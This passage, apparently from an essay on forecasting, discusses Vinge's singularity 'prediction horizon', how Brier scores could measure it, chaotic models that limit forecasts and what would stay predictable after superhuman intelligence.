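Such a forecast can be resolved only if unpredictability is measurable, and Brier scores offer a way to measure it. Forecasters could answer the same kinds of question one month, one year and five years ahead, and someone could compare their scores with those of a simple rule, such as always giving the historical frequency. The horizon is the longest lead time at which the forecasters still beat the rule. A singularity in this sense would be a period when the horizon fell sharply. Forecasters could then answer a resolvable question such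 as "By 2035, will expert forecasts about AI made one year ahead do no better than the historical frequency?"

Faster change alone could reduce how far ahead forecasters can see. Keyfitz observed that when change accelerates, people have a greater need to know the future, but it also becomes harder to see. Suppose forecasters can now see about five years ahead, and that they are limited by the amount of change rather than the passage of time. If change became ten times as fast, they could see only six months ahead, even if they were as skilled as before and no machine was more intelligent than they were.

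Forecasts can also have a horizon without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which the price of a product depends on supply and demand in the previous period. With some supply and demand curves, the price becomes chaotic, so small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If an error of 1% doubles every year, it reaches 64% after six years, and the forecast is nearly worthless. Measuring the present ten times as accurately extends the useful forecast by only 3.3 years. This horizon always stays about the same distance ahead, whereas Vinge meant a barrier at a fixed point in history that people approach as time passes.

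Sandberg thought that data on past trends could probably neither support nor dispute Vinge's prediction horizon, because extending a trend assumes that an existing process continues, while Vinge's argument depends on the arrival of a new kind of mind. Experts are usually poor at long-range forecasting even without a singularity, so bad forecasts for 2040 would be evidence of a horizon before then only if they were worse than the forecasts earlier experts made over the same length of time.

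Some things would still be predictable after superhuman intelligence, so Vinge's claim is also stronger than it needs to be if it means that nothing would. Physical limits would still apply, so a forecaster could be nearly certain that no machine would send a signal faster than light or use more energy than it could obtain. An average chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger program but can predict with great confidence that the program will win. Forecasts of this kind depend on knowing the stronger player's aim, which is obvious for a chess program but might be the hardest thing to predict about a superhuman intelligence.
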